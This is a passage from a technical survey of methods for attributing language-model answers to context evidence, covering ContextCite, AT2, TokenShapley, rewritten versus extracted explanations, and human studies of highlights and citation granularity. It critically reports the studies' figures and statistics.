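Ignoring the constant factor, the method needs about 15 evaluations for an error of 0.1 and about 215 for an error of 0.01, whether the context has a thousand tokens or a million. Each evaluation takes more work than an ordinary pass. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method limited to the same kind of evaluation can reduce the number needed by more than a constant factor.

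The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens are weak. Negation could be a problem, since the effect of "safe" depends heavily on "not". Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and tested their method on a small retrieval task. We don't yet know how well it works on large models and difficult questions. The method estimates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would give two equivalent sentences almost no credit.

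### Learning which attention weights to trust

Another way to save computation is to learn from ablations once and reuse the results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. A language model has many attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the earlier tokens. Some heads focus on text that is relevant to the answer, while others focus on text that seems unrelated, so a simple average can be misleading. AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head:

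Score of a piece = θ₁ × attention from head 1 + θ₂ × attention from head 2 + …

The researchers chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects of random ablations. They used 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 ablations would use that many passes to explain 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only for a system that explains more than 2,000. After training, explaining an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The coefficients apply to only one language model, so they must be learned again for each new model.

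AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with many ablations. It did well with both single tokens and sentences, even though the researchers trained it only on tokens. This is good evidence for treating the unit as a setting, at least when the method learns from many examples instead of estimating every word's effect from a few dozen ablations.

A good causal explanation can be unhelpful to a reader. Asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, the model answers 21 yards and adds that he made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head focuses on exactly those three numbers in the passage. They plausibly explain how the model found the shortest distance, but a reader who saw only "27 21 25" would learn very little. Highlighting the numbers in the original passage would work better.

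### Explaining a single word of the answer

ContextCite can explain any part of an answer, but *TokenShapley* is designed for users who want to check a single word, such as a name or a year. It first stores every token in the context with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a word in the answer, it represents the question and the answer up to that word in the same way, and searches for stored tokens that follow similar text. It then calculates how much each stored token helps to predict the answer word.

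These calculations test a simple predictor that copies the next word from the most similar place in the context, instead of running the language model on altered contexts. This takes little enough compute to make exact Shapley values practical, but the values describe the simple predictor, and the language model may have worked differently.

The method also gives positive credit only to context tokens that are identical to the answer word. If the answer is "William", then "William" in the context can get credit, but "duke" and "Hastings" can't. If the model writes "twenty-one" where the context has "21", then "21" gets no positive credit, even though it is the correct source. The method is therefore good at finding where a copied word came from, but it can't identify the other words that led the model to copy it.

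*TokenShapley* scores a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. In two tests with marked keywords, it found the right passage more often than a method that compares a model's internal representations of words. With Llama-3-8B, the figures were 92.5 percent against 83.9 on one dataset and 82.2 against 70.8 on the other. These tests check whether the method finds the right passage for a word, not whether it finds the right words within that passage.

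*TokenShapley* agreed only slightly better than ContextCite with human labels of where the answer was. When each method selected five sentences for questions from Natural Questions, *TokenShapley* had an F1 of 0.417, compared with 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 ablations. But ContextCite was better at finding what the model depended on. When Llama-3-8B summarized news articles, removing the sentences that ContextCite selected with 64 ablations lowered the log-probability of the summaries by 1.38, compared with 1.01 for those *TokenShapley* selected.

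### Influence that passes through earlier text

All these scores can miss evidence that influences an answer indirectly. Suppose a context gives someone's birth year as 1990, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence. Removing the birth year from the context makes little difference, because the model can still calculate the age from its own first sentence.

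*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* addresses this by also measuring how earlier parts of a response influence later ones. It replaces negative scores with zero, scales the scores for each part so that they add up to 1, and follows every path back to the context. Suppose the sentence about the man's age gets 0.8 of its influence from the sentence about his birth and 0.1 directly from the context sentence. If the sentence about his birth gets 0.9 of its influence from that context sentence, the total is:

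0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

The direct score of 0.1 would have made the context sentence look unimportant. Replacing negative scores with zero means the graph can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely, but keeping them generally gave worse results.

The tests used sentences as the unit. Methods based on removal can delete or replace whole sentences. For methods that score tokens, the researchers averaged the token scores in each sentence. Adding the scores instead can rank the sentences differently. If the 44-word Hastings sentence has a total score of 5, all of it from relevant words, its average is 0.11. Cutting the 19 words about Sicily would raise the average to 0.20 without changing the total. Averaging therefore favours sentences with few irrelevant words. Adding favours long sentences because they collect many small scores.

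On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, the graphs spread credit more evenly across the sentences that mattered, an average improvement of 40 percent over the same methods without graphs. They also did better in every test that removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the effect on the answer. These problems suit the method because they require several steps. When the answer is one sentence, the graph adds nothing because there is no earlier text to trace. The paper didn't compare its graphs with ContextCite or AT2.

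*Tokengeist* (2026) extends this kind of tracing to conversations in which a model takes many turns and uses tools. The tracing worked with both attention weights and ContextCite. On one of the two benchmarks, ContextCite recovered the links between turns better than attention weights did for two of the four models tested (55.3 against 52.3 and 54.0 against 50.0). But ContextCite needed 64 passes over the conversation each time it scored a piece of text, while the attention-based method needed one.

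## The case for rewriting the evidence instead of selecting it

All the methods so far select text from the context. This limits how good the evidence can be, because sentences often need other sentences to supply names, explain pronouns and make connections clear. When a sentence about arc lights refers to Tesla's firm only as "The company", the selected evidence must either include the long sentence that names the firm or leave the reader unsure which company is meant. A system that writes its own evidence can replace "The company" with the firm's name.

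Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked people to judge thousands of Wikipedia sentences and found that only about 30 percent made sense alone without changes. The sample left out each article's first sentence, which is usually the easiest to understand.

Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize-then-Answer*, argue that evidence should therefore be a short summary written for the question. In one of their examples, a selected sentence begins "His film roles includes", and nothing else in the selection identifies the actor. Their summary, "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in The Golden Compass", names him and omits the description of the film as a British-American fantasy adventure.

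### Training a model to write evidence

In their system, an explainer reads the question and the paragraphs and writes a summary. A question-answering model then receives only the question and that summary, so the explanation is not post-hoc.

The main difficulty is a lack of examples to learn from. HotpotQA has about 90,000 training questions, and people had written explanations for only 2,379 of them. Inoue and colleagues trained the explainer in three stages:

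1. They started with a model that could already summarise news articles.
2. They trained it on the human-written explanations, which are strings of short factual statements.
3. They continued with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The explainer writes one summary by always choosing the likeliest next token and another by sampling. If the sampled summary earns a higher reward, training makes it more likely, and if it earns a lower one, less likely.

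The reward is the geometric mean of scores for brevity, new wording, relevance, grammar and whether the summary leads the question-answering model to the correct answer. A zero on any score therefore makes the reward zero. Chen and colleagues instead use a weighted sum for Grow-and-Clip, so a very short text can partly make up for being uninformative.

One of the scores measures whether the summary contains the correct answer. This encourages the explainer to work out the answer itself, so the second model has little to do except copy it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to extractors therefore applies here too.

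### How many explanations were sufficient?

To test the explanations, Inoue and colleagues showed crowd workers a question and an explanation without the original paragraphs. The workers said whether the explanation was sufficient and gave the answer they inferred from it. If that answer was wrong, their judgement counted as a "no".

| Evidence | Paragraph length ÷ evidence length | Judged sufficient | Answer F1 |
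|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled by people | 4.4 | 72% | 79.7 |
| Explanations written by people | 11.1 | 90% | 85.2 |
| Sentences selected by a model | 4.2 | 70% | 69.4 |
| Summaries written by the explainer | 12.2 | 72.5% | 67.6 |

The first two rows are good evidence for rewriting. The human-written explanations were less than half as long as the labelled sentences and were sufficient much more often, in a sample of 100 of each. Every insufficient set of labelled sentences contained the answer, but understanding it required information from elsewhere in the paragraphs, such as the name a pronoun referred to.

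The advantage of rewriting is much smaller when models produce the explanations. The workers judged 145 of the explainer's 200 summaries sufficient, compared with 140 of 200 sentence selections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearer benefit is that the summaries were about a third as long.

Inoue and colleagues also report that 128 of the summariser's 145 correct answers had sufficient explanations (88 percent), compared with 124 of 151 for the sentence selector (82 percent). These denominators count only correct answers, so they differ between the two systems. (The summariser also happened to produce 145 sufficient explanations, but these are not the same 145 questions.)

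| Result | Sentence selector | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sufficient explanation | 124 | 128 |
| Correct answer, insufficient explanation | 27 | 17 |
| Wrong answer, sufficient explanation | 16 | 17 |
| Wrong answer, insufficient explanation | 33 | 38 |

The summariser gave a correct answer with a sufficient explanation for 64 percent of the 200 questions, and the selector did so for 62 percent, a difference of four questions. More than half of the six-point gap in the reported percentages is because the summariser answered fewer questions correctly. If it had answered 151 correctly, as the selector did, with the same 128 sufficient explanations, its reported percentage would have been 85 percent.

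Inoue and colleagues suggest that the selector's longer evidence contained stray cues that let the question-answering model guess correctly. If so, better explanations are worth losing some of those correct guesses, though someone who only wants the right answer may disagree.

### The information bottleneck

The trade-off between short and sufficient explanations also has a general mathematical form, called the information bottleneck. If X is the input, Y the answer and Z the explanation, the aim is to choose Z to maximise:

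I(Z;Y) − β × I(X;Z)

The function I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards an explanation for identifying the answer. The second penalises it for carrying details of the input, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. The table compares three invented explanations.

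| Explanation | Bits about the answer | Bits about the input | Score if β = 0.01 | Score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2 | 60 | 1.40 | −4.00 |
| Concise | 2 | 20 | **1.80** | 0.00 |
| Hint that rules out two answers | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | **0.50** |

With the larger β, an explanation that doesn't settle the question scores highest. As with Grow-and-Clip, which explanation scores highest depends on the weight. The objective also measures the amount of information instead of the number of words, so repeating a sentence exactly adds no penalty, even though it wastes the reader's time.

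*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this objective to improve explanations that a large language model has already written. The system compresses an explanation into 12 lists of numbers, and a small language model turns these into new text. Training favours lists that keep little of the original explanation but still predict the question and answer. The researchers trained the system to recover human-written explanations that they had damaged, for example by repeating phrases, reversing negations or adding loosely related sentences.

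On commonsense questions, this shortened the explanations by 44 percent. On a three-point scale, human ratings of conciseness rose from 1.73 to 2.59, but sufficiency rose only from 2.02 to 2.17, well below the 2.83 for human-written explanations. The model that writes the new text can also read the old explanation, so information can bypass the bottleneck. Even so, removing the bottleneck made explanations longer and less like the human-written ones.

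### How short can an explanation be?

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, measured how quickly explanations lose their value as they get shorter. Seven language models explained their answers to 2,590 multiple-choice science questions, then rewrote each explanation under nine word limits, from 10 to 90 percent shorter. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read each explanation with the question and options. The probability it assigned to the correct option was the sufficiency score. The researchers masked option letters and exact copies of the options, but an explanation could still give away the answer in other words.

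In English, the small model's accuracy was 71.2 percent without explanations and between 85.0 and 90.7 percent with the full ones. With explanations 90 percent shorter, accuracy stayed above 84 percent when DeepSeek V3.1 or GPT-4o-mini wrote them, preserving about two thirds or more of the gain. When Llama 4 Scout or Mistral Small 3.1 wrote them, accuracy fell below 75 percent, and most of the gain was lost. How much an explanation can be shortened without losing much accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model that writes it.

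Accuracy fell faster when the researchers repeated the test in Persian. They write that full explanations raised both accuracy and sufficiency for every model, but two of their Persian sufficiency scores (66.1 and 71.6 percent) are below the 72.8 percent they report without explanations.

The 72.8 percent figure is doubtful. Without explanations, the small model answered 47.9 percent of the Persian questions correctly. When it chose a wrong option, it can't have given the correct one a probability above 0.5. Even if it gave the correct option a probability of 1 every time it was right, the average probability of the correct option could be at most 0.479 + 0.521 × 0.5 = 0.74. To reach 0.728, that probability would have to be close to 1 whenever the model was right and close to 0.5 whenever it was wrong. This is very unlikely, so the accuracy figures are a safer guide.

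These questions came without a source text, so the study shows how briefly a model can explain an answer to another model, but not whether a short explanation would be faithful to a document.

### The case for exact quotation

Defenders of extraction reply that a rewritten explanation can include claims that aren't in the source. A model might explain the Hastings answer by writing "William the Conqueror fought at the Battle of Hastings". This is true, but the context mentions only that an expedition on his behalf led to the conquest. A program can check a quotation word for word, and FiD-Ex's sentence markers prevent invented quotations.

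An example from Li and colleagues shows how easily additions end up in a rewritten explanation. The source says that a Latin celebration has brought many visitors and performers to a city. The rewritten explanation says that people gather at "the city's main square", which the source never mentions. The researchers present this as an improvement, and it is, because the previous version contradicted the source.

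Inoue and colleagues found only one invented fact when they examined 30 insufficient summaries. The explainer had dated the game Icehouse pieces to 1996 instead of 1987, which made it impossible to tell whether the game came out before Kill Doctor Lucky, also from 1996. But this check would miss many invented facts. If the explainer had written 1990, the crowd workers would have inferred the right answer and the summary would probably have counted as sufficient.

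Rewriting also makes evidence slower to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* by Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), people checked whether cited sources supported each sentence of an answer. They took more than 40 percent longer when the quotations were paraphrased. With an exact quotation, a reader only has to confirm that it isn't taken out of context.

However, people found answers more useful as the wording moved further from the sources. The largest gains came when the model could also drop details and draw conclusions. One question was whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted answer lists facts about both films and directors, including birth dates, but doesn't include a yes or no. The rewritten answer is "no", with the two nationalities.

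Worledge and colleagues had the model choose quotations first, then write from them. With this order, at least 95 percent of the citations supported something in their sentence, even in the rewritten versions. A system could therefore show the rewritten text and keep the quotations available for readers to check.

Exact quotation doesn't guarantee a good selection either. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only exact passages. Its best extractor had an F1 of 53.6 against the words the researchers had marked, and the best large language model they tested scored 48.7. Both therefore left out many marked words, included many unmarked ones, or did some of each. The test is small, with 100 pairs of queries and passages, and the right selection is often debatable.

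### Replacing only the unclear references

A compromise is to keep the original sentence and change only what a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text. Choi and colleagues call this decontextualization. The new sentence must make sense alone and be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original in its context.

In one example, the original sentence begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The edited version replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Other edits complete a partial name or remove a connecting word such as "therefore". *Get the gist?* (2023) points out that a summary doesn't have to meet this standard, because it can rely on the question for context.

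Small edits aren't always enough to make a sentence stand alone. Annotators judged that about 10 percent of the Wikipedia sentences needed major changes, often because they were part of a story. A pilot study found news and literary texts considerably harder.

Choi and colleagues trained a language model to make the edits. Two of the researchers judged 67.5 percent of a sample of its sentences to be fully and correctly decontextualized, compared with 78.5 percent of the sentences people edited. The model often missed a necessary edit but very rarely invented a fact. Today's models should do better. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) reports better results with more powerful Llama models, and *FaithLens* (2025) simply prompts a model to make the smallest revision that lets a claim stand alone.

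Readers seem to like rewritten evidence. Choi and colleagues showed people different versions of the evidence for 150 questions. Raters preferred the edited sentence to the original in 730 judgements and the original in 426, with 364 ties. They also preferred the edited sentence to the full paragraph, by 850 to 456. But people had made these edits, and the researchers chose only sentences that needed editing. Raters liked an edit less if it added irrelevant background, such as a description of a ballad for a question that asked only when it was written.

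Cutting the 19 words about Sicily from the Hastings sentence leaves "their duke" unclear. If we then replace "their" with the noun it refers to, the evidence begins "An expedition on behalf of [the Norman adventurers'] duke, William the Conqueror" and continues unchanged to "in 1066".

This version has 26 words instead of 44. It keeps the expedition as the subject of "led", and brackets mark the edited words. A program can check everything outside the brackets against the source, and a reader can find the Norman adventurers in the source too. "The Duke of Normandy" would sound more natural, but Normandy doesn't appear in the context.

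## Does cutting words help the reader

People who favour selecting words argue that irrelevant words distract readers, while those who favour whole sentences reply that these words give readers context they need. In the Hastings sentence, for example, the words about Sicily show whose duke William was. The students who rated Grow-and-Clip's output saw only shortened texts, so their ratings can't show whether cutting words helps readers.

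Papers on this subject often don't distinguish between deleting the unselected text and highlighting the selection within the full text. The difference matters most when the selection is bad. If a system selects "take these tablets with alcohol" from a leaflet and deletes the rest, the reader can't see the "Do not" that came before it. If the system highlights the same words in the full leaflet, "Do not" is still visible, although a hurried reader may skip it.

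### Showing only the selected words

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers parts of film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. The parts came from LimitedInk, a model that selects a fixed share of a review's words, favoring unbroken phrases, and classifies the review from those words alone.

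The researchers took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and selected 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the words in each. For comparison, they picked the same number of words at random, in about as many separate stretches. They replaced everything else with ellipses of random length so that the 110 participants couldn't tell how long a review was. No participant saw the same review twice.

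When people read only 10 percent of the words, their accuracy was 0.61 with the model's selections and 0.63 with random words. The model's selections did better when they were longer, as the F1 scores for negative reviews show.

| Share of words shown | Model's selection | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

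Shen and colleagues conclude that the gains level off at around 40 percent, though the score for positive reviews still rose from 0.81 to 0.85 between 40 and 50 percent.

The gap at 10 percent is too small to show that random words are better. Participants completed 1,169 sets of five reviews, with one review at each length, so each of the two accuracy figures comes from roughly 585 judgements. Chance would often produce a two-point difference. The researchers report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares the labels people chose, not their accuracy. It is safer to conclude that the shortest selections did not detectably help people more than random words did.

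The 40 percent figure probably doesn't apply to question answering. A reviewer's opinion tends to run through the whole review, with praise and criticism mixed together, whereas Min and colleagues found that one sentence is usually enough to answer a SQuAD question. The participants also had to guess the answer, while someone reading evidence already has an answer to check. Finally, the participants read fragments separated by ellipses, which Grow-and-Clip is designed to avoid.

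LimitedInk was right about all 100 of these reviews, but its shortest selections were of little use to people. So a high informativeness score, which depends on what a model can recover from the selected words, doesn't guarantee that a person could work out the answer from them.

### One sentence or the whole passage

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested evidence for factual questions that people had typed into Google. Participants saw a question, a system's answer and text from Wikipedia, then accepted or rejected the answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

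The evidence was either the sentence containing the answer or the whole passage of about 100 tokens around it. Some participants read the evidence, and others heard it, as they would from a voice assistant. Each combination had 75 participants.

| Evidence | Correct decisions when reading | Correct decisions when listening |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Whole passage | 77.6% | 70.4% |

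Readers did slightly better with the passage, though the difference could be due to chance. Listeners did clearly better with the sentence. A listener can't skip an irrelevant clause or go back to an important one, so extra words hinder listeners more than readers. Nearly 65 percent of listeners thought the passage was too long, while over 85 percent of readers thought the same passage was the right length. The argument that irrelevant words distract people is therefore much stronger for speech than for text on a screen.

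González and colleagues also wrote summaries that were as long as the single sentence but included more of the passage's information. Listeners made correct decisions 71.3 percent of the time with these summaries and 68.1 percent of the time when they heard only the answer and the system's confidence in it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that dense text is hard to take in by ear even when it is brief.

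Readers accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers when they saw one sentence and 30 percent when they saw the passage. Most of the mistakes involved evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. Another 30 to 35 percent involved evidence that shared words with the question. In one example, the system answers 30 when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. Many people accepted this answer even though the evidence gave 30 as the total for the National League and the American League, with 15 teams in each.

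That sentence at least contains the correction. A procedure that selects the shortest text supporting "30" could cut the mentions of the American League and the 15 teams, leaving even a careful reader no way to notice the mistake.

Leaving out a necessary sentence may also do more harm than including an unnecessary one. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, asked 40 people to judge answers to 25 HotpotQA questions. Each person saw evidence sentences from one of three systems or from the human labels. On the full set of test questions, one system found 93 percent of the labelled sentences, while an existing system found 85 percent. It also selected more unnecessary sentences: 67 percent of its selections matched the labels, compared with 78 percent for the existing system. People still judged its answers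 more accurately than those of the other two systems. This is only weak evidence for longer selections, because each group had about ten people and each system gave its own answers.

### Which scores track readers' performance?

Schuff and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores rank systems in the same order as people's results. The standard score for HotpotQA, joint F1, combines the quality of the answer and the evidence. It ranked the three systems in the reverse order of how accurately people judged their answers. Recall of the labelled sentences ranked them in the same order as people's accuracy.

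Joint F1 can reward useless evidence. If a system gives the right answer and selects one of two labelled sentences, it gets partial credit, even when the sentence it missed is the one that contains the answer. The researchers therefore proposed a score for whether the answer appears in the evidence:

LocA = share of answers inside the evidence ÷ (1 + share of answers outside it)

For the existing system, 67.5 percent of answers were inside the evidence and 11.6 percent were outside, so its LocA score was 0.675 ÷ 1.116 = 0.60. (Some answers came from article titles, which count as neither.) A system that could answer only from its selected sentences scored 0.717 ÷ 1.015 = 0.71, and people accepted the fewest wrong answers from it. LocA correctly ranked all three systems by how many wrong answers people accepted. So did a score based on removing up to four of the selected sentences and checking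 whether the answer changed.

These matches may be partly luck. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so an irrelevant score has a one-in-six chance of ranking them correctly. The researchers also compared 19 scores with 10 measures of people's performance, which gave chance matches many opportunities to appear. But the objection to joint F1 doesn't depend on those rankings, because an answer is hard to check when the evidence omits it.

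### More text or an explanation

People may need more than a sentence to check an answer that combines several facts. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three paragraphs selected by a search program, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

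| Support | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 19% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the accuracy figures and the share of answers each group accepted (71.5, 64.7 and 86.5 percent). The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. People with the written explanation accepted nearly all the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones.

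The language model was prompted to write explanations justifying the answer, although it sometimes produced arguments against a wrong one. The search program also looked for text resembling the given answer, right or wrong. Even so, people who saw its paragraphs caught most of the errors. A likely reason is that whole paragraphs often include facts that contradict a wrong answer, even in text that a selection procedure would treat as irrelevant. For answers that were lists or summaries, people did somewhat worse with the paragraphs than with the full article, but the difference was not significant.

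*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

### Highlighting words or sentences

Only one of the studies described here compares words with sentences while keeping the display the same. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to classify film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Everyone saw the full text, but one group saw it without highlights, another with words highlighted, and a third with sentences highlighted. The highlights marked what had mattered most to a model's classification and covered at most 10 percent of the text.

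| Highlights | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on Wikipedia articles | Time for 50 Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, and on the Wikipedia articles they were also much faster. On the film reviews, every group took about 35 minutes. But highlights of either kind lowered accuracy on the reviews, which people could already classify well without help.

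Zafar and colleagues describe sentences as significantly better than words, but neither difference in accuracy (p = 0.03 and p = 0.10) met their threshold of 0.017, which was corrected for multiple comparisons. Each person judged 50 texts, so the groups had only 12 to 15 people, and one or two careless participants could have noticeably shifted a group's average.

The highlighted sentences were also not always whole, because the researchers cut off any highlight that exceeded the 10 percent limit. The average film review has 232 words in ten sentences, so the limit is about the length of one average sentence, and many highlights must have stopped partway through a sentence. On the reviews, the experiment therefore came closer to comparing scattered words with an unbroken stretch of text. It supports the penalty for gaps that Lei and colleagues used at least as much as it supports selecting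 whole sentences.

### Are sentence highlights more reliable?

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether the highlights are robust. They trained two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights. A robust method should select nearly the same text for both, since the copies made nearly the same predictions. They then compared a trained model with one whose final layers they had randomised. In that test, the selected text should differ between the two models if the method is robust.

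They selected text with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and compared the top quarter of sentences or words. For one model on the film reviews, the two trained copies had exactly the same top sentences for 53 percent of reviews and never exactly the same top words. The trained and randomised models had no top sentences in common for 49 percent of reviews, and no top words in common for 8 percent.

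Some of this contrast arises because a short text has far fewer sentences than words to choose from. The top quarter of ten sentences is two or three, so complete agreement and complete disagreement are both fairly likely. Two random choices of three sentences from ten have nothing in common 29 percent of the time, while two random choices of 58 words from 232 almost always share some. On Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, the selections of words agreed better between trained copies for all four models tested.

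Across all the models and datasets, sentences did better than words in 8 of 12 comparisons between trained copies and in 10 of 12 comparisons with a randomised model. With another method, Integrated Gradients, words did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons with a randomised model. Whether sentences do better than words therefore depends on the method.

SHAP relies on random samples, so its results can change between runs on the same text. Removing whole sentences gave more stable results than scoring words in all 12 cases. Scoring words and adding up the scores in each sentence usually gave less stable results than leaving the word scores separate. The improvement seems to come from having fewer pieces to test.

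### Faster checking and missed errors

More recent experiments on answers from language models have found that highlights save time, but poor ones can make readers less accurate. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), 12 people checked answers against a full text. Without highlights, they took 172 seconds per answer and were right 84.1 percent of the time. When the paper's own method highlighted sentences, they took 149 seconds and were right 86.4 percent of the time. With poor highlights from a weaker model, they took 163 seconds, but accuracy fell to 77.3 percent. With so few participants, the small gain in accuracy from good highlights could easily be due to chance.

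The paper also cites a user study by Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) as evidence that sentences are the best size for checking answers. The comparison is only with paragraphs and whole documents, so it doesn't show whether highlighted words would work better.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller highlights. Its method prompts a language model to mark key facts in a question and any accompanying passage, along with the matching phrases in the model's step-by-step answer. In the test, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic problems and questions from DROP. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same text without them.

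| Display | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 27.8% |
| Highlighted phrases | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 45.2% |

The highlights made the students faster and more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Part of the difference in acceptance may come from the two-minute limit, because the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have made them look better at rejecting wrong answers and worse at accepting right ones.

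Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still improve people's accuracy overall, because language models are usually right. By their figures, this holds only if more than about 75 percent of the answers are right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, people with highlights would make about 185 mistakes, rejecting about 140 right answers and accepting 45 wrong ones. Without highlights, they would make about 219 mistakes, rejecting about 191 right answers and accepting 28 wrong ones.

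But someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would make only 100 mistakes. When most answers are right, overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well people check them. Checking is meant to catch the wrong answers, and in this example people accepted 17 more of those with the highlights.

One of the accepted mistakes shows how this can happen even when all the text is visible. The question is how many field goals Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentions kicks of 46 and 19 yards, and later a game-ending kick of 37 yards. The model answered two and did not highlight the third kick. The students could have found it by reading to the end of the passage, but the highlights gave them little reason to read that far.

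None of these experiments compares trimmed phrases with whole sentences as evidence for the same answers. Shen and colleagues varied the number of words but never showed a whole sentence as the alternative, González and colleagues compared sentences with longer passages, and Nguyen and colleagues had no group with highlighted sentences. A direct test would show everyone the same right and wrong answers and separately vary whether the selection is a phrase or a sentence and whether the rest of the text stays visible. The results should include how often people accept wrong answers, because time and overall accuracy can both improve even when people accept more of them.

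## Which unit lets a language model cite its evidence correctly

Short evidence saves the reader time only if it contains the support for the answer. When a language model cites numbered pieces of the context, as in FiD-Ex, it must locate that support more precisely if the pieces are smaller.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that numbering single sentences makes citations much worse than numbering blocks of several sentences. Their study is the most direct test of the question so far. But their scoring favours large blocks, and models trained to cite sentences do much better than their results suggest.

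### The same document in blocks of six sizes

Wang and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The models answered 585 English questions about long documents, whose average length ranged from 4,600 to 17,500 words depending on the dataset. Each prompt contained the whole document, divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Only the numbering changed between block sizes. The models added citations as they wrote, and their answers contained 60,976 statements in total.

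Another language model then judged the citations. Precision is the share of cited blocks that contain something relevant to the statement. Recall is 1 if the cited blocks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. Citation F1 combines precision and recall.

A fair comparison between citing single sentences and citing blocks of sentences has to hold the amount of cited text fixed. Suppose only one sentence in a 64-sentence document supports a statement, and a model cites at random. A single sentence has a 1 in 64 chance of being the right one, while a block of eight has a 1 in 8 chance of including it. Blocks would look eight times better only because they contain more text. If the model cites eight different single sentences, the chance is also 1 in 8.

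Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the statements by how many sentences they cited in total, and compared block sizes only within each group. These are the results for Llama-70B:

| Sentences cited | Smallest blocks compared | Citation F1 | Best blocks | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 sentence | 0.506 | 2 sentences | 0.588 |
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 0.507 | 4 sentences | 0.687 |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 0.372 | 8 sentences | 0.667 |
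| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 0.398 | 4 sentences | 0.677 |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 0.495 | 32 sentences | 0.688 |

(The smallest size rises in the last two rows because models rarely cite that many separate sentences.)

Excluding the group with two or three sentences, there are 16 comparisons, one for each combination of model and amount of text. The best block was larger than the smallest available block in all 16, and it had four or eight sentences in 12.

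Block size can also change which model scores higher. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B with blocks of two (0.536 to 0.393) but lower with blocks of four (0.547 to 0.694).

Answer correctness changed little when models moved from single sentences to the block size with the best citations. The change ranged from −2.3 percent (Llama-8B) to +4.4 percent (GPT-OSS-120B), so larger blocks don't seem to make answers much less accurate. Some groups show losses of 14 to 22 percent, but these figures are less reliable because the same answer can count towards several groups.

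### Differences between tasks

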